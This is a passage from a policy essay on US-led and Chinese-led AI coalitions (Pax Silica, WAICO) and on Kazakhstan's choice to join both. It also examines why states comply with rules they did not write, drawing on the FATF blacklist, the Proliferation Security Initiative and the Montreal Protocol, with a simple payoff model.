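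Rich states did better by bargaining. During Trump's visit to the Gulf that week, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both been in the middle tier, announced huge data centre projects with American companies. In November 2025 Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to a leading AI company in each country.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration launched Pax Silica in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology policy institute, lists seven countries that signed at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, India in February and the Philippines in April. A larger group joined at a summit in Washington on 25 June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative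 uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine newcomers that week, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten. The newcomers included Kazakhstan and the EU, for which the European Commission signed. By August there were 25 signatories.

Joining was easy because the *Pax Silica Declaration* requires little of its signatories. They "encourage efforts" to work together on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models. They also "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government decides its own policy. In return, members "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The Declaration sets no quotas or deadlines, does not name China, and does not forbid members from joining other bodies.

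It also contains nothing about democracy or repression. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, and Kazakhstan's government tolerates little opposition. Pax Silica is therefore only partly an AI entente. Its growth shows that many states want a place in an American-led supply chain, but is poor evidence that they would accept Amodei's condition on how they treat their citizens.

India's accession was Pax Silica's biggest gain, since 13 months earlier Washington had put India in the middle tier. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some Indian commentators saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Fear of being subject to those chokepoints is a good reason to join. India signed during an AI summit it hosted in New Delhi. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)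 reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, urged states there to reject global governance and pursue "real AI sovereignty", by which he meant running AI under national control with American technology. Beijing uses "sovereignty" to mean the freedom to choose a supplier, so a government that wants both kinds has some reason to deal with both countries.

The Philippine government's choice set off a domestic dispute. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes large demonstrations in November against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Protesters had already gathered outside the American embassy in Manila in August. President Marcos has not withdrawn, but withdrawing might be a popular move for a later president.

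### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, thirty-five countries signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (usually called the AI Opportunity Statement). Some were members of Pax Silica, and others only wanted to work more closely with Washington on AI. The statement favours "pro-growth" regulation, joint research and cross-border investment, and supports both open and closed models. The signatories will also "explore opportunities" to export their AI technology together.

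This is even less demanding than the Declaration. It contains no safety tests or limits on dangerous capabilities, and MLex summarises it as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. A coalition that wanted to slow AI development would have to persuade these governments to accept nearly the opposite.

### WAICO

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, but for a year no country formally announced it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* mentions Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia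 and Cameroon. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU member signed.

The agreement's stated principles are familiar from Chinese diplomacy. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists respect for the purposes of the UN Charter, "extensive consultation", shared benefits and a people-centred approach. The organisation (WAICO) aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, but WAICO is independent of the United Nations. Beijing elsewhere calls the UN the main channel for governing AI.

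Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO rests on a treaty that members must ratify or formally accept. Published accounts describe a modest role for it. According to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, it will help members exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies and start joint research and education projects. None of these accounts mentions inspections, compulsory tests, a duty to buy Chinese products or a ban on joining other groups. At the conference that opened the next day, Xi also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years.

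Iran joined the organisation in August, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, which also describes a first summit in Beijing. By November, China had ratified the agreement and the number of founding members had risen to 38, according to a Chinese foreign ministry briefing reported in Mchunu (2026), *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*. Russia accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as both the date the treaty takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it, so it may have confused the two.

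### Who joined which body

The table combines these reports with a list of Pax Silica members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) and an account of Central Asian membership in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia*, from the Turkish research centre ANKASAM. Together, they name only 21 of Pax Silica's 25 signatories and fewer than half of WAICO's 38, so the table is incomplete for both bodies.

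| Choice | Signatories named in these reports |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica only | United States, Argentina, Australia, Britain, Costa Rica, the EU, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| Both | Kazakhstan |
| WAICO only | China, Belarus, Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela |
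| Neither | More than 100 states, apparently including Turkmenistan |

The last row follows from the totals. Even if the Commission's signature counts for all 27 EU members, the two bodies together cover fewer than 90 of the United Nations' 193 members, so the most common response to the two invitations has been to accept neither. Some of these governments may distrust both sides, but others may be waiting or may never have received a serious offer.

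### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan is a clear case of a hedger. It borders Russia and China and has tried since independence in 1991 to keep good relations with every major power, a policy it calls "multi-vector". In *Kazakhstan*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Kassenova (2026) calls the country a "lightweight" by conventional measures of power but says it matters as a connector and buffer between larger neighbours.

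Kazakhstan's minerals give it something to bargain with. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), the country mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025. Kazakh uranium made up 28 percent of deliveries to American civilian reactors that year, second only to Canada's. A Kazakh mining group plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, and the country has begun refining antimony. China's ban on mineral exports to the United States, which is currently suspended, covers both gallium and antimony.

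Kazakhstan has much less to offer in AI itself. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a paper from the London defence research institute RUSI, argues that the country needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington on 25 June. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke second at the conference there, after Xi, and said that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. He offered Astana, the capital, as WAICO's regional centre.

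These reasons are compatible. American companies sell the best chips, Chinese developers give away good models, and Kazakhstan can sell minerals to either country. The Declaration also didn't require Kazakhstan to stay out of WAICO, so it broke no promise by joining.

### The draft letter

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the draft warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that countries could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft did not name China, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that its point was "you can't have it both ways".

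With the letter, Washington would have changed the terms after countries had signed, by reading a duty of exclusivity into a non-binding text that does not contain one. An international court would be unlikely to call this coercion, because a coalition may choose its members and the reported penalty was exclusion from Pax Silica, not a cut in chip supplies or a threat to Kazakh exports. A hedging state could still object that these were not the terms on which it had joined.

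China replied on 19 August, when the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian repeated its usual position and opposed "forcing countries to take sides" (Sajid, 2026). China gave up nothing by saying this, because WAICO had not asked Kazakhstan to leave Pax Silica. China was less tolerant when South Korea and Lithuania made choices it disliked, so it may be showing restraint here because it has little at stake.

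As far as is publicly known, Washington never sent the letter. Reuters described the draft as undated and could not establish when the department meant to send it or whether it would change first. In August, Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* and bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* reported that the department had not sent it. By the end of November, no report had emerged that it was sent later. American diplomats may have delivered the same message in private, and every signatory learned from the leak what some officials wanted.

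### What happened after the leak

Kazakhstan made no public comment on the draft and stayed in both bodies. On 18 August, its academy of sciences and China's agreed to build an AI platform for scientific research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). The signing is better evidence that Kazakhstan saw no need to cancel existing plans than of the resistance Eurasianet sees in it, because two national academies would hardly have negotiated such an agreement in the four days after the leak.

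Uzbekistan, a WAICO member that also wants American technology, was more open. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said on 24 August that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models, while China offered open-source models that were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he said. Eurasianet took this as a hint to Washington. Khodjaev was also comparing quality and price as any buyer would, and a coalition could respond to that more easily by lowering prices than by sending a letter.

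The United States continued to court Central Asia. *Central Asia's Growing Role In US Critical Minerals Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, describes an October visit to Samarkand by Secretary of State Marco Rubio with about 200 American business leaders. They met ministers from all five Central Asian states, four of which belong to WAICO. A week later, RUSI still counted Kazakhstan among Pax Silica's signatories.

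Other WAICO members have not obviously suffered either. Trump promoted American AI to South-East Asian leaders in Manila on 17 November and asked for more cooperation on rare earths. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Pitches US Leadership In AI And Energy To Southeast Asian Leaders* reports that he also highlighted expanded special forces training with Indonesia, one of WAICO's founders. That same month, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The invitation was partly for show, but it made the demand for exclusivity appear to come from the United States.

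Washington may have held back because carrying out its threat would have hurt its own plans, a weakness Schelling saw in threats. Expelling Kazakhstan would have removed Pax Silica's only Central Asian member just as American officials were looking for minerals outside China's control.

### A smaller group moves ahead

On 15 November, ten Pax Silica members signed a further text in San Francisco, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The signatories call the protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and plan five working groups on subjects including supply chains and AI security. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

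Kazakhstan did not sign, but this is weak evidence that it was being punished. All ten signatories had joined Pax Silica by February, before Kazakhstan did. Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did not sign either. The meeting may still show how Washington could deal with hedging states without an ultimatum, by keeping them as members and doing the sensitive work in a smaller group.

Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, called the ten members an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration defines what members want to protect from "hostile actors" and leaves each government to act on that definition, but it contains no blockade.

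### Whether partners trust American supply

Governments seldom say in public how far they trust American supply, but their experience since 2025 gives them reasons for doubt. India was placed in the middle tier in January 2025, was no longer subject to the tiers by May, and joined Pax Silica in February 2026. The US restriction of 12 June 2026 then cut off Indians, along with everyone else, from Anthropic's most advanced models. British and Japanese users also lost access, although their countries had been in the top tier and had signed the Declaration at its launch.

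Thirteen days later, 35 governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The restriction evidently did not deter them, perhaps because the G7 had just discussed keeping American AI for trustworthy allies and signing was an easy way to look like one. They may also have been confident that the interruption would not last. Either motive would have given them reason to sign, so the signatures alone don't show which explanation is right.

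Governments' purchases are more informative. Khodjaev gave price, not fear of being cut off, as his reason for wanting Chinese models, so states that hedge do not always distrust Washington. But a second supplier is useful whatever the motive. China is hardly a safer supplier than the United States, since its proposed export controls could limit future access to its best models. A state that depends on either country can lose access because of a decision it had no part in, which strengthens the case for buying from both.

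### What a signature can prove

Only one country belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, but much of the division between the two camps is older than AI. Japan, Britain and Australia are American treaty allies and would probably have stayed out of a Chinese-led organisation anyway. Most of Pax Silica's members also joined before WAICO existed, so they did not turn down WAICO to join. Even India's absence from WAICO may have more to do with its border dispute with China than with anything it signed in New Delhi.

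States with something to gain from each side, such as Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Indonesia, are more informative cases. None of them is known to have left WAICO after the leak, and WAICO's membership grew from 29 to 38 between July and November. This suggests that a vague threat of exclusion did not deter many states, but the evidence is limited because Washington never openly made the threat or carried it out.

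The lists are even weaker evidence of compliance. The Pax Silica Declaration requires almost nothing specific, so a member could hardly violate it in a way that others would notice. Checking whether a government keeps American chips out of China would mean examining its export licences, its customs inspections and the customers of its data centres. Malaysia, for example, began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed. The United Arab Emirates signed the Declaration in January 2026, but that does not show whether smugglers have stopped using the country as a route to China.

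## Whether states comply with rules they did not agree to

Governments sometimes follow rules they never accepted. Taiwan cannot join the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Its government adopted the treaty's limits anyway, partly to avoid trade restrictions. Governments also sometimes break rules they have agreed to. Several wealthy countries helped write the international rules against money laundering but enforce them badly. An AI entente would ask outsiders to follow rules on chips, testing and inspection that they had no part in making. Whether they would comply depends on why states obey international rules when no world government can enforce them.

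### Fear, advantage and legitimacy

*Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (Hurd 1999) gives three reasons why a state might obey a rule. The state may fear punishment by a stronger power (coercion), calculate that obeying serves it better than any alternative (self-interest), or believe that it ought to obey, in which case it regards the rule as legitimate.

Coercion and self-interest are easy to confuse because a state calculates whether to comply in response to both threats and offers. Hurd separates them by asking whether the state ends up worse off than it was before. He has mainly physical force in mind, but the test is also useful for trade. A state that accepts inspections to regain access to chips it used to buy freely is worse off than before, while a state that could never buy those chips may be better off accepting the same inspections.

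The three motives also differ in how long they last. A power that relies on coercion has to spend heavily on surveillance and can expect little compliance when it is not watching. Each use of force causes resentment and makes voluntary compliance less likely later. Self-interested states keep recalculating and will leave as soon as they find a better option. A state that considers a rule legitimate obeys mostly out of habit. Legitimacy therefore takes fewer resources to maintain than coercion, but Hurd notes that it takes more in the short run, which is a problem for a coalition that expects decisive AI within a few years.

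A state can find a rule legitimate because of its content, the procedure that produced it, or the body that issued it. Being excluded from the drafting therefore damages the rule's legitimacy but may not destroy it. A government might think a coalition's ban on AI-designed pathogens is right regardless of who wrote it, and still reject the coalition's rules on who may buy chips.

Fear, calculation and belief in a rule's legitimacy all produce the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell from the outside which is at work. Leaders' explanations are also unreliable, because leaders want to look like good international citizens or shrewd bargainers. Hurd uses sovereignty as his test case and argues that states largely take the norm of non-intervention for granted, which fits legitimacy better than fear or calculation. If he is right, an outsider that objects on grounds of sovereignty is appealing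 to one of the most firmly established rules. Hurd also observes that people who believe strongly in one rule may break another that conflicts with it, so a government could evade the coalition's terms and believe it was right to do so.

### An illustrative choice

A simple model shows how the terms of an offer affect a state's response. Suppose the coalition offers a state access to its chips and AI models on certain terms. *V* is the value of that access to the state, and *K* is what the state gives up by honouring the terms, including autonomy. If the state evades the terms, the coalition detects it with probability *p*, and the state then loses *S*. *A* is the value of the state's best option outside the coalition, such as buying from China.

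A state that joins and follows the terms gets *V* − *K*. One that joins and evades them gets *V* − *pS* on average, since it loses *S* if the coalition catches it, which happens with probability *p*. One that stays out gets *A*. The numbers below are invented, and *V* = 10, *p* = 0.5 and *S* = 8 throughout.

| Cost of terms and outside option | Join and comply | Join and evade | Stay out | Best choice |
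|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 3, *A* = 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | Comply |
| *K* = 5, *A* = 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | Evade |
| *K* = 5, *A* = 8 | 5 | 6 | 8 | Stay out |

In the second row, the terms are more burdensome, perhaps because the coalition has added inspectors or a condition about domestic politics. In the third, a rival supplier has also improved its offer.

A state inside the coalition complies only if *K*, the burden of the terms, is less than *pS*, the expected punishment. In the second row, *K* is 5 and *pS* is 4, so the state does not comply. The coalition could restore compliance by raising the chance of detection, *p*, above 0.625 or the penalty, *S*, above 10.

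Better policing can also drive states away. If *K* is 5 and *A* is 5.5, the state joins and evades, because evading is worth 6. If the coalition then raises the chance of detection to 0.75, evading is worth 4 and complying is still worth 5. Both are below *A*, so the state leaves. Whether its departure helps the coalition depends on whether the coalition can do more about a cheating member than about an open outsider. In the third row of the table, policing achieves nothing because the state is not a member. To attract it as a compliant member, the coalition would have to cut *K* below 2. Raising *V* above 12 would also bring the state in, but it would evade, because complying would still be worse for it than the expected punishment.

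The model has no term for legitimacy. One could add it by lowering the payoff from evasion for a state that thinks the terms are fair. If that payoff fell by 2, the state in the second row would get 4 from evading and 5 from complying, so it would comply without any new inspectors. Hurd would consider this a simplification, because a state that has truly accepted a rule no longer sees cheating as an advantage it must resist.

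The model also treats the choice as final, but a state may join now, use the access to build its own industry, and leave once *A* has grown. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, although the ministry that signs is seldom the customs office or company that has to comply. It also assumes that a state must choose between *V* and *A*, while Kazakhstan has so far kept both by joining Pax Silica and WAICO.

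### How a blacklist changed outsiders' laws

The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a few other, mostly European, governments. It has only about 40 members and its standards are not legally binding, but it expects every country to meet them. Most non-members have promised to do so through regional bodies. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse described an early coercive phase in which the Task Force's members told other countries to comply whether or not those countries had helped make the standards.

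The Task Force published its first blacklist in 2000 and had removed every name by 2006. It had already stopped adding countries, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund objected. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) describes compliance in that period as mixed.

The Financial Action Task Force began a new listing system in February 2010. Assessors rate each country's rules, and a country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing. If it does not improve in time, the Task Force publishes its name and the faults it must correct. Most of these countries go on a "grey list" of governments that have promised to reform. The Task Force has asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

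Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the punishment for being listed comes from banks. Regulators require banks to identify their customers and look harder at risky ones, and in 2021 they imposed close to $2 billion in fines for such failures. Banks have no agreed way to judge how risky a country is, so many use the list. Customers in a listed country then wait longer and pay more for international payments, and some lose the service altogether. Local banks, which normally oppose regulation, begin lobbying for it. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pushed for reform.

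Morse tested this by comparing how quickly countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing. About 20 countries had such a law in 2009, and more than 100 did six years later. In 2009, about 20 percent of the countries that were never listed had one, while none of those later listed did. She estimates that after 60 months almost all listed countries had one, compared with about 25 percent of the others. Listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. Germany and Brazil, which the Task Force did not list, were slower than some listed countries. The countries that depended most on cross-border banking complied fastest.

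The Task Force listed the countries with the weakest rules, which complicates the comparison because they had the most reforms left to make. But governments with weak rules are usually less able or willing to reform, so one would expect them to move more slowly. They overtook the others instead, which is good evidence that listing changed their laws.

Case-Ruchala and Nance doubt that banks did the harm Morse describes. Morse found that bank lending to countries fell after they were listed, but gaps in the data limited her sample to 10 of the 47 listed countries. When Case-Ruchala and Nance included all 47, the fall was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They point out that banks consult many competing lists and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, which are more useful than a grade for a whole country. In their view, governments reform because they believe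 listing will hurt them.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) for the Inter-American Development Bank, reaches a different conclusion. It compares financial flows around the listing date with the flows expected from other economic conditions, and separately tests for a sudden change when the Task Force publishes its decision. It estimates that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with most of the effect in emerging and more open economies. After a country leaves the list, it recovers only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

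Governments decide whether to comply based on the loss they expect, so fear of listing could have changed laws whichever estimate is right. One official told the political scientist J. C. Sharman that the prospect was like "a gun to the head". If the harm is real, though, rules written elsewhere have seriously harmed poor countries. For a time, no international bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru. Morse notes that a country such as Fiji, with little financial crime, might reasonably ask why it needs these laws. In *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford to) Win*, Al-Jarani (2017) argues that high-income countries have imposed a failed approach on the rest of the world.

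The governments that wrote the rules also gained from leaving the punishment to banks. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book, notes that at least 18 American allies have been on the grey list, and that the list spares Washington some of the political damage of coercing them directly. But governments cannot fully control how banks respond. The Task Force has urged banks to judge clients individually rather than abandon whole countries, with limited success.

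### Laws on paper and what banks do

States can adopt a rule in law without fully complying with it in practice. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96 percent of states fully or largely meet the Task Force's requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet banks in many of these states fail to screen customers properly. Leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In field experiments, researchers posing as suspicious customers often passed banks' checks, and wealthy countries were among the worst offenders.

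Several of the countries with the most influence over the Task Force's standards did not make their own banks obey them. This matters for the sovereignty debate because critics of a closed coalition often assume that states follow rules better when they have helped to write them. Helping to write a rule may make it more legitimate to a government, but the government still has to impose it on companies that profit from breaking it.

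A missing law is easy to detect, so the model's *p* is close to 1 and a government gains little by pretending to have passed one. A careless bank is much harder to detect. States therefore complied on paper, where others could check, but often evaded the rules in practice. In response, the Task Force also began grading how well the laws work, and it gives this more weight in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025.

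Compliance may not achieve a rule's purpose either. Morse finds fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks in countries with strong laws against terrorist financing, but cautions that the laws may not be the cause, since worried governments take many measures at once. Preliminary results in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* show terrorism still rising three years after a country's listing. A coalition could likewise persuade a hundred parliaments to pass AI safety laws yet change very little in their countries' data centres.

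### Stopping ships without China, India or Indonesia

In December 2002, at the request of the United States, Spanish warships stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. No law forbade the sale, and the United States let the ship go. President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative the following May to make it easier to intercept weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. Eleven countries, most of them American allies, published its principles in September 2003. Participants promise to search suspect ships under their own flag or in their own waters, and to seriously consider letting other states board their ships. The promise is not legally binding, and participants are supposed to act within existing law.

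The dispute was mainly about that law. On the high seas, a ship normally answers only to the country whose flag it flies, with exceptions such as piracy. Ships also have a right of innocent passage through other countries' coastal waters. China supported the goal of stopping proliferation but said it worried that participants might board ships without legal authority. It also had reason to avoid a confrontation over North Korean cargo.

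India objected to intrusive boardings and to the privileges of a core group that set the initiative's direction. It had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it also had reason to worry about how participants would treat its nuclear programme. The US Congress made India's participation an aim of American policy in 2006, while preparing to allow nuclear trade with India. India got the nuclear deal two years later but never joined the initiative. In the model's terms, it obtained most of *V* without incurring *K*, because Washington wanted India's partnership for other reasons.

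Indonesia's objection was closest to the one outsiders might make to an AI coalition. In March 2006 it turned down a request from Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, to join the Proliferation Security Initiative. Its foreign ministry argued that the initiative conflicted with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and that a group of countries had created it for a particular aim outside any multilateral process. Indonesia controls several of the main sea routes between the Indian and Pacific oceans, so its absence mattered in practice.

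The initiative nevertheless grew to more than 100 endorsing states. Endorsement required little of them, and for many it was an easy way to please Washington. The most useful additions were narrower, legally binding boarding agreements, which the United States signed from 2004 with Liberia and Panama, then the world's two largest ship registries, and later with nine other countries. If American officials suspect a Liberian ship, they ask Liberia for permission to board, and may treat two hours of silence as consent. Two small countries thus agreed, as sovereign states, to open a large part of the world's merchant fleet to boarding.

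In 2011, Belize gave such consent, permitting the US Navy to board the *Light*, a cargo ship sailing under its flag that the Navy suspected of taking missile parts from North Korea to Burma. The crew refused, and the Navy chose not to force its way onto the ship, which eventually turned around and went home without delivering its cargo. Nobody outside North Korea learned for certain what the cargo was.

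The initiative's overall effect is difficult to judge because participants keep most operations secret, and growth in their number does not prove success. American officials credited the initiative with the October 2003 interception of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, but others involved described the operation as separate intelligence work.

China's later behaviour is more encouraging for advocates of inspection. In 2004 it voted for a Security Council resolution requiring every state to have laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, after negotiators removed a reference to interdiction. In 2009 it voted for a resolution calling on states to inspect suspicious North Korean cargo, which required the flag state's consent for inspections on the high seas. China could have vetoed both resolutions. It accepted a limited version of the measures from the Security Council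 after refusing to accept them from an American-led group, which is roughly what Wang Yizhou's version of non-interference would allow.

### Trade limits and a fund for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of a rule that a minority of states first agreed to and all states eventually joined. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it on the first day, in September 1987. They agreed to reduce their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam and which destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Developing countries that used small amounts of CFCs got ten extra years to comply.

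The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from them, and later imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. This kept factories from moving to countries without limits. Staying outside also became less attractive as more countries joined, because the market open to outsiders shrank. South Korea, which exported many such goods, joined in 1992.

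The threat was not enough to persuade China and India to join. Both used few CFCs per person but expected to sell hundreds of millions of people their first refrigerators, and they pointed out that rich countries had caused almost all of the damage. Together they had more than a third of the world's population, and growth in their CFC use could eventually have cancelled much of what the treaty's members achieved.

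In London in June 1990, members agreed to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and rich members promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and its decisions need a majority of each group. China and India therefore gained both money and a share of control over how the fund spent it.

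The earlier numbers help to explain why the combination worked. One state stays out because complying is worth 5 (*K*) and staying out is worth 8 (*A*). Trade limits that reduce *A* to 5 bring it in, but it then evades the rules, because evading is worth 6. A fund that covers 3 of the state's costs, without trade limits, raises *K* to 8, but that only equals the value of staying out. With both measures, complying is worth 8, evading 6 and staying out 5. The real governments did not calculate this way, but the example shows why a penalty for outsiders and help for members can do more together than separately.

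The timing suggests that the fund was decisive for China and India, because they had known about the trade limits since 1987 and joined only after the London meeting. It does not show that money alone would have been enough, because other circumstances also favoured the treaty. Only a few companies made CFCs, several were developing replacements, and switching cost less than many had expected. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

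Some producers violated the ban on the chemical CFC-11. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. The next year, researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. The Chinese government denied that the problem was as large as the measurements implied, but it stepped up inspections, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect the violation without inspectors entering China because the gas drifted to neighbouring countries, but detection took about six years.

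### How AI compares with the three regimes

The table compares the conditions that helped or hindered each regime with those an AI coalition would face. The AI entries are judgements and could change as chips and models change.

| | Chokepoint | Alternatives open to an outsider | Visibility of violations | Defectors who could defeat the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force | International banking | Few for lawful trade | High for laws, low for banks' conduct | Several large financial centres |
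| Proliferation Security Initiative | Ship registries, ports and sea routes | Other routes, including by air | Low without good intelligence | One supplier and one buyer |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Own production, or replacement chemicals | High, but delayed | One or two very large economies |
| AI coalition | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Chinese chips, smuggled chips and downloadable models | Moderate for large data centres, low for what they compute | One for a dangerous model anyone can download; one or two for a race to superintelligence |

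An AI coalition's chokepoint is strong for now, but it covers less than it appears to. A country cut off from international banking can hardly trade, whereas a country that cannot buy the best chips can still download a Chinese model and run it on older chips. The Task Force's power has also lasted because nobody has built an equally good banking network. China is already trying to build a substitute for American chips, and each improvement to that substitute raises *A* for every state that could buy it.

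A different kind of substitute would help the coalition. Governments gave up CFCs fairly easily because other chemicals could cool a refrigerator. If safer AI systems could do most of what states wanted from dangerous ones, *K* would fall in the same way. Tegmark's tool AI is one such proposal. It would appeal less to a government that wants the most powerful systems for military advantage, which was not a reason governments wanted CFCs.

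AI rules are hardest to enforce where violations leave no trace. The coalition could easily check whether a country had passed a testing law, as the Task Force checks countries' laws. Finding out whether a laboratory had secretly trained a forbidden model would be harder, like finding out what a bank tells its customers in private. Training a model releases nothing like CFC-11 that outsiders could detect in the air. Without inspections or reliable monitoring built into chips, *p* would be low where the danger was greatest, and the coalition would have to compensate with very large penalties or with terms that states had little wish to evade.

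How many states must comply depends on what the coalition wants to prevent. Few countries have enough computing power to train the most advanced models, so a limit on superintelligence would mainly require compliance from China and the states that host large data centres or let chips pass through. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates could be as important to controlling chips as Liberia and Panama, which register many of the world's ships, are to controlling shipping. Their consent to inspections would achieve more than signatures from fifty countries without data centres, and the coalition could afford to pay them well for it.

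Many more states matter for preventing misuse of existing models. Anyone can copy a model once a developer has released it, so a single country that permits the release of a dangerous one could make everyone else's rules ineffective. Even states with no AI industry would need working police forces, laboratories and hospital networks, which many could not afford. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's would suit this problem better than a blacklist, which might produce new laws quickly but would do little to help a ministry that has no one to enforce them. Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits with supportive countries partly resembles such a fund, but he has not proposed giving the recipients half the votes, as the Montreal fund does.

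China is a harder case on AI than any of the states that the Task Force listed or the ozone fund paid. The Task Force tells a country on its grey list what to correct and removes it once it has done so. Under the ozone agreement, China and India knew which chemicals they had to give up and what they would get in return. The American chip controls include no such terms. Their supporters want China to remain behind, and Beijing could not gain the right to buy Nvidia's best chips by accepting any safety test or inspection. The coalition therefore offers China nothing for complying, and a state in that position will comply only out of fear or because it considers the rule right.
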